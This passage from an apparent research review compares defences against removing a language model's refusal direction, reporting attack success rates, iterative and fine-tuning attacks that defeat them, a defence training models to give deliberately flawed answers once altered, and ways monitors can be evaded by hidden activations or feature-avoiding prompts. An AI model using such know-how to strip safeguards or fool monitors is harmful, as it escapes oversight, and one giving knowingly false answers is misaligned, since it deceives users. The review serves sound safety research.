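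Brugere and colleagues weaken the signal that the subtraction relies on. They measure how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along the refusal direction:

separability = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average projections of the two groups and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. If the averages are 8 and 2 and both variances are 1, the separability is 36/2 = 18. If training moves the averages to 5.5 and 4.5, it falls to 0.5, and the groups largely overlap. A model could also reach a low value by forgetting which requests are harmful, so the training penalises any departure from the original model's refusals and answers.

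The table shows how often attacks succeeded with and without each defence, except for INSEP, where the figures are average harm scores out of 100.

| Defence | Model | Attack | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Gemma 3 1B | Removing the refusal direction | 93 | 49 |
| Decoy | Llama 3 8B | Removing the refusal direction | 85 | 1.8 |
| Decoy | Llama 3 8B | Heretic | 88.7 | 18 |
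| INSEP | Qwen2.5 7B | Removing the refusal direction | 80 | 5 |
| INSEP | Qwen2.5 7B | Heretic | 85 | 17 |

The figures for ART look worst partly because Kuo and colleagues tried many edits of each model and counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if any edit produced a harmful answer.

### How well these defences last

Attackers who tried only once succeeded against the decoy 1.8 per cent of the time. Muhamed and colleagues also tested an attacker who removes the direction they find, computes a new one on the altered model and repeats the process. That attacker succeeded up to 65 per cent of the time. The same attacker succeeded 58 per cent of the time against the best of the older defences they tested, all of which require fine-tuning the model.

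Defences also tend to fail against attacks they were not trained to resist. Kuo and colleagues examined two existing defences against harmful fine-tuning. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning and trains the model to stay safe afterwards, while SEAM arranges the weights so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general abilities. Removing the refusal direction, which needs no fine-tuning, worked 85 to 97 per cent of the time on an unprotected Llama 3.1 8B and 73 to 96 per cent on the same model protected by SEAM, across three sets of harmful prompts.

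The results for TAR are less clear, because on one of these sets the attack succeeded 26 per cent of the time in one experiment and 83 per cent in another. TAR also made the model much less capable, lowering its MMLU score from 68 to 47 per cent. Unlike TAR and SEAM, ART protects better against direction removal than against fine-tuning. On Llama, it reduced the success of direction removal from 99 to 65 per cent but left that of fine-tuning at 77 per cent. With ART and TAR together, the two rates were 67 and 43 per cent, which is better overall but still far from secure.

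Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six earlier defences, using five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. To avoid rewarding a model for being broken, they multiplied three quantities:

score = (1 − harm) × worst quality measure × share of MMLU score kept

The quality measures are how often answers are coherent, how often they address the question, and how often the model answers harmless requests instead of refusing. These measures matter because one defence reduced Qwen2.5 7B's harm score to about 0.04 under direct removal, but only 54 per cent of its answers were coherent.

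INSEP averaged 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for the undefended models. Each of the six earlier defences did worse than no defence on at least one model. According to Young's review, one of the six, ReFAT, had cut the success rate of direction removal on Llama 3 8B from 53 to 10 per cent, but Brugere and colleagues found that it barely helped on Qwen2.5 7B.

INSEP's lead needs independent testing because its designers ran the comparison. Most of their attacks computed the refusal direction from prompts that overlapped INSEP's training data, although one used separate prompts. The designers did not test fine-tuning, or attacks that optimise a direction against the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with undefended models. Young adds that defences built to mislead attackers who look for a direction may lose their value if they stop looking for one,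 as users of Heretic's default method already have.

In *TamperBench*, the broadest test of fine-tuning attacks, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied eight kinds of fine-tuning and one attack on activations to 21 open-weight models, five of which had a published defence. They tried 40 versions of each attack and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. Every model reached a harm score above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack. The defence TAR lowered the highest harm score for Llama 3 8B from 0.88 to 0.76, but the defended model answered 18 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack, compared with 45 per cent for the original.

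Some defences worked against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps and made only 2 per cent of the data harmful, a tuned version of a defence called Booster reduced the harm score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it failed against a full-strength attack. They cite a review which found that designers often claim their defences resist thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while the best defences in outside tests have withstood only several hundred. Differences in attack strength may explain this gap.

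If developers can't protect a model's refusal, they might delete its dangerous knowledge instead, so that removing refusal would leave little to recover. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports tests of this idea using harmless stand-ins for that knowledge, such as recalling facts and running code. No method tested met all three requirements for a useful one: working on a finished model, surviving both fine-tuning and direction removal, and leaving other skills intact.

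### A defence that makes altered models give false answers

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that attackers will remove refusal and tries to make the resulting model useless to them. He trained models to behave normally until someone removes the refusal direction, and then to answer dangerous requests fluently but with a critical detail wrong, so that the attacker can't easily tell which answers to trust.

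A harmless experiment shows why the condition works. Russinovich trained copies of Qwen3 14B to begin certain replies with a marker word. When he simulated removal of the refusal direction during training, the probability of the marker rose from 0.5 per cent before a real attack to almost 100 per cent after it. When he trained without the simulation, the probability fell from 78 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

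In the main test, seven of eight models met his criteria. After an attack, 51 to 90 per cent of their answers to new dangerous requests contained a flaw that another model judged fatal to the procedure. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same attack. A human expert's audit suggests the true differences are about half as large, though still positive.

Attackers who combined many answers to the same question could recover correct procedures for about 8 per cent of prompts with Qwen3 14B and 62.5 per cent with Qwen3.5 27B. Fine-tuning the attacked Qwen3 14B on answers from another uncensored model reduced its rate of fatal flaws from 83 to 30 per cent. The defence is also useless if the original model is already public, because an attacker can use that model instead.

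This defence is the most relevant to honesty because it deliberately makes a model say false things. The defended models did no worse on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, so they probably still had the correct information. Their false answers look more like dishonesty than ignorance, although Russinovich did not establish what the models internally represented as true.

The defence could also deceive people who download an uncensored copy for a legitimate purpose, without knowing that the original developer trained it to give false answers. These answers spread beyond the subjects used in training to other requests for procedures, and some falsified procedures could be more dangerous than the real ones. Even before any attack, one defended model gave specific wrong values for harmless laboratory procedures about 5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

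Russinovich acknowledges that someone could use the same method to plant misleading behaviour in a model. A saboteur would need to train the model but would not need interpretability tools. However, the condition that triggers the false answers came from research on refusal directions. Russinovich has not released any defended model and says a release would need a clear warning to people who might use altered copies.

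### Protecting abstention and honesty

The other defences protect a model's refusal of unsafe requests. Their designers did not train models to keep abstaining, stating well-calibrated confidence or being honest after an attack, so the results provide little evidence about whether those behaviours can survive tampering.

In principle, a developer could adapt the method of simulating an attack to protect abstention. During training, the developer would remove the direction linked to abstention and reward the altered model for still saying "I don't know" about invented books and people. But abstention is harder to define than refusal, because most models should refuse the same harmful requests, while the questions a model should decline to answer depend on what it knows. For honesty, the developer would also need to know what the model believes.

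Hiding a direction from attackers could also hide it from defenders. Brugere and colleagues cite evidence that training can change a model's activations so that they evade classifiers while its behavior stays the same. If a developer made a model's internal representations of known and unknown names hard to tell apart, a monitor that relies on the difference might stop working. A decoy could also undermine the remedy Aidakhmetov and colleagues proposed for tampered vectors, which requires knowing the true refusal direction.

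Existing test suites could at least measure the problem. After each attack on refusal, researchers could ask the altered model about things that don't exist and compare its stated confidence with its accuracy. A defence that preserves refusal but lets the model invent answers would then score lower than it does today.

### Whether published findings help attackers

Arditi and colleagues defended publishing the refusal direction partly on the grounds that fine-tuning could already remove refusal. This is a reasonable point about determined attackers, but hobbyists eagerly adopted the edit, which they would have had little reason to do if it offered them nothing new. The finding probably led more people to remove refusal, even if it hardly changed what an expert could do.

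The fine-tuning argument is more convincing for implanting false beliefs and stopping a model from abstaining, which fine-tuning already does better than steering. It is weakest for monitors inside commercial products. Barez and colleagues warn that if attackers learn which features a monitor tracks, they may be able to write prompts that avoid activating them. They raise the same concern about published accounts of how a model recognises dangerous requests. Outsiders can't fine-tune the copy of a model that a company runs for all its users, so these details could give them something new.

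Those who favour openness can reply that a monitor is poor if it works only while its design is secret. Barez and colleagues partly agree, since they advise developers to test their systems against adversaries who fully know the safeguards. A company can do that and still keep its current list of monitored features private. The secrecy then adds some protection, but the monitor doesn't depend on it.

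### Whether secrecy hides weaknesses

The tests of refusal defences are good evidence for openness. Outsiders found gaps in TAR and SEAM because they could study and reproduce both methods. Openness also helped research on abstention. Ferrando and colleagues had published two well-known features, which allowed Che and Li to show that these features have little influence within their natural range. If the features had stayed private, people might still believe that a monitor or a saboteur could rely on them.

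Publishing that a defence has failed shows attackers which models are easier targets. Brugere and colleagues concede this in their ethics statement but argue that silence would leave developers relying on protection that doesn't work. Their argument seems right for defences already in use, but it is less clear for an unfixed flaw in one company's product, where a short delay would let the company repair it.

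Barez and colleagues think researchers should tell developers about serious flaws in deployed models before publishing, and should sometimes withhold detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour. But they reject dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research in general, because openness lets others check results and find failures.

Giving developers advance notice works only if they can still fix the problem. A company can update a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. For an open-weight model, advance notice mainly helps with the next release.

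Secrecy may also be hard to keep. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways outsiders could obtain technical know-how from AI companies, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to obtain some of it. The basic method of finding a refusal direction could leak this way because it can be explained in a sentence. Anyone who knows the method and has the weights and a few hundred prompts can repeat the calculation, so keeping a particular vector private would delay them very little.

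Defenders may not gain more from publication than attackers do. They have an advantage with closed models, because the developer can apply a published method to the weights and most attackers cannot, but both sides can apply it to open-weight models. Honesty steering has roughly doubled an auditor's success at finding hidden behaviour, though researchers measured this in models they had altered themselves. Public use of refusal removal is much better documented than this benefit to defenders.

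### Papers, tools and altered models

Researchers can describe a finding without releasing the code, the vector or an altered model, and they differ in what they withhold. Brugere and colleagues released neither the models they defended nor the ones they attacked. Russinovich released his training code and numerical results but withheld the altered models and the false answers used in training. Young released most of the edited models from his comparison but withheld five versions of Gemma 2 27B.

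Other researchers can't fully reproduce Russinovich's results without the material he withheld, including the exact training data. Young's models let others check his measurements, but they also give people a model that no longer refuses, without even the small effort of running Heretic. A description of the method and the scores would serve many readers without giving anyone such a model.

General tools are harder to classify because they have many uses. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma models. Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up features and steer some models. Withholding these tools would slow outside research considerably but remove little that an attacker needs, because most of the attacks on refusal and truthfulness need only a direction found by subtraction.

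Steering interfaces call for more caution, because they let customers change the activations of a model they may not otherwise control. Korznikov and colleagues found that features with harmless labels can also weaken refusal, so blocking only the features that sound dangerous would not be enough. But a provider can limit steering strength, check the steered model's answers, keep records and close a customer's account.
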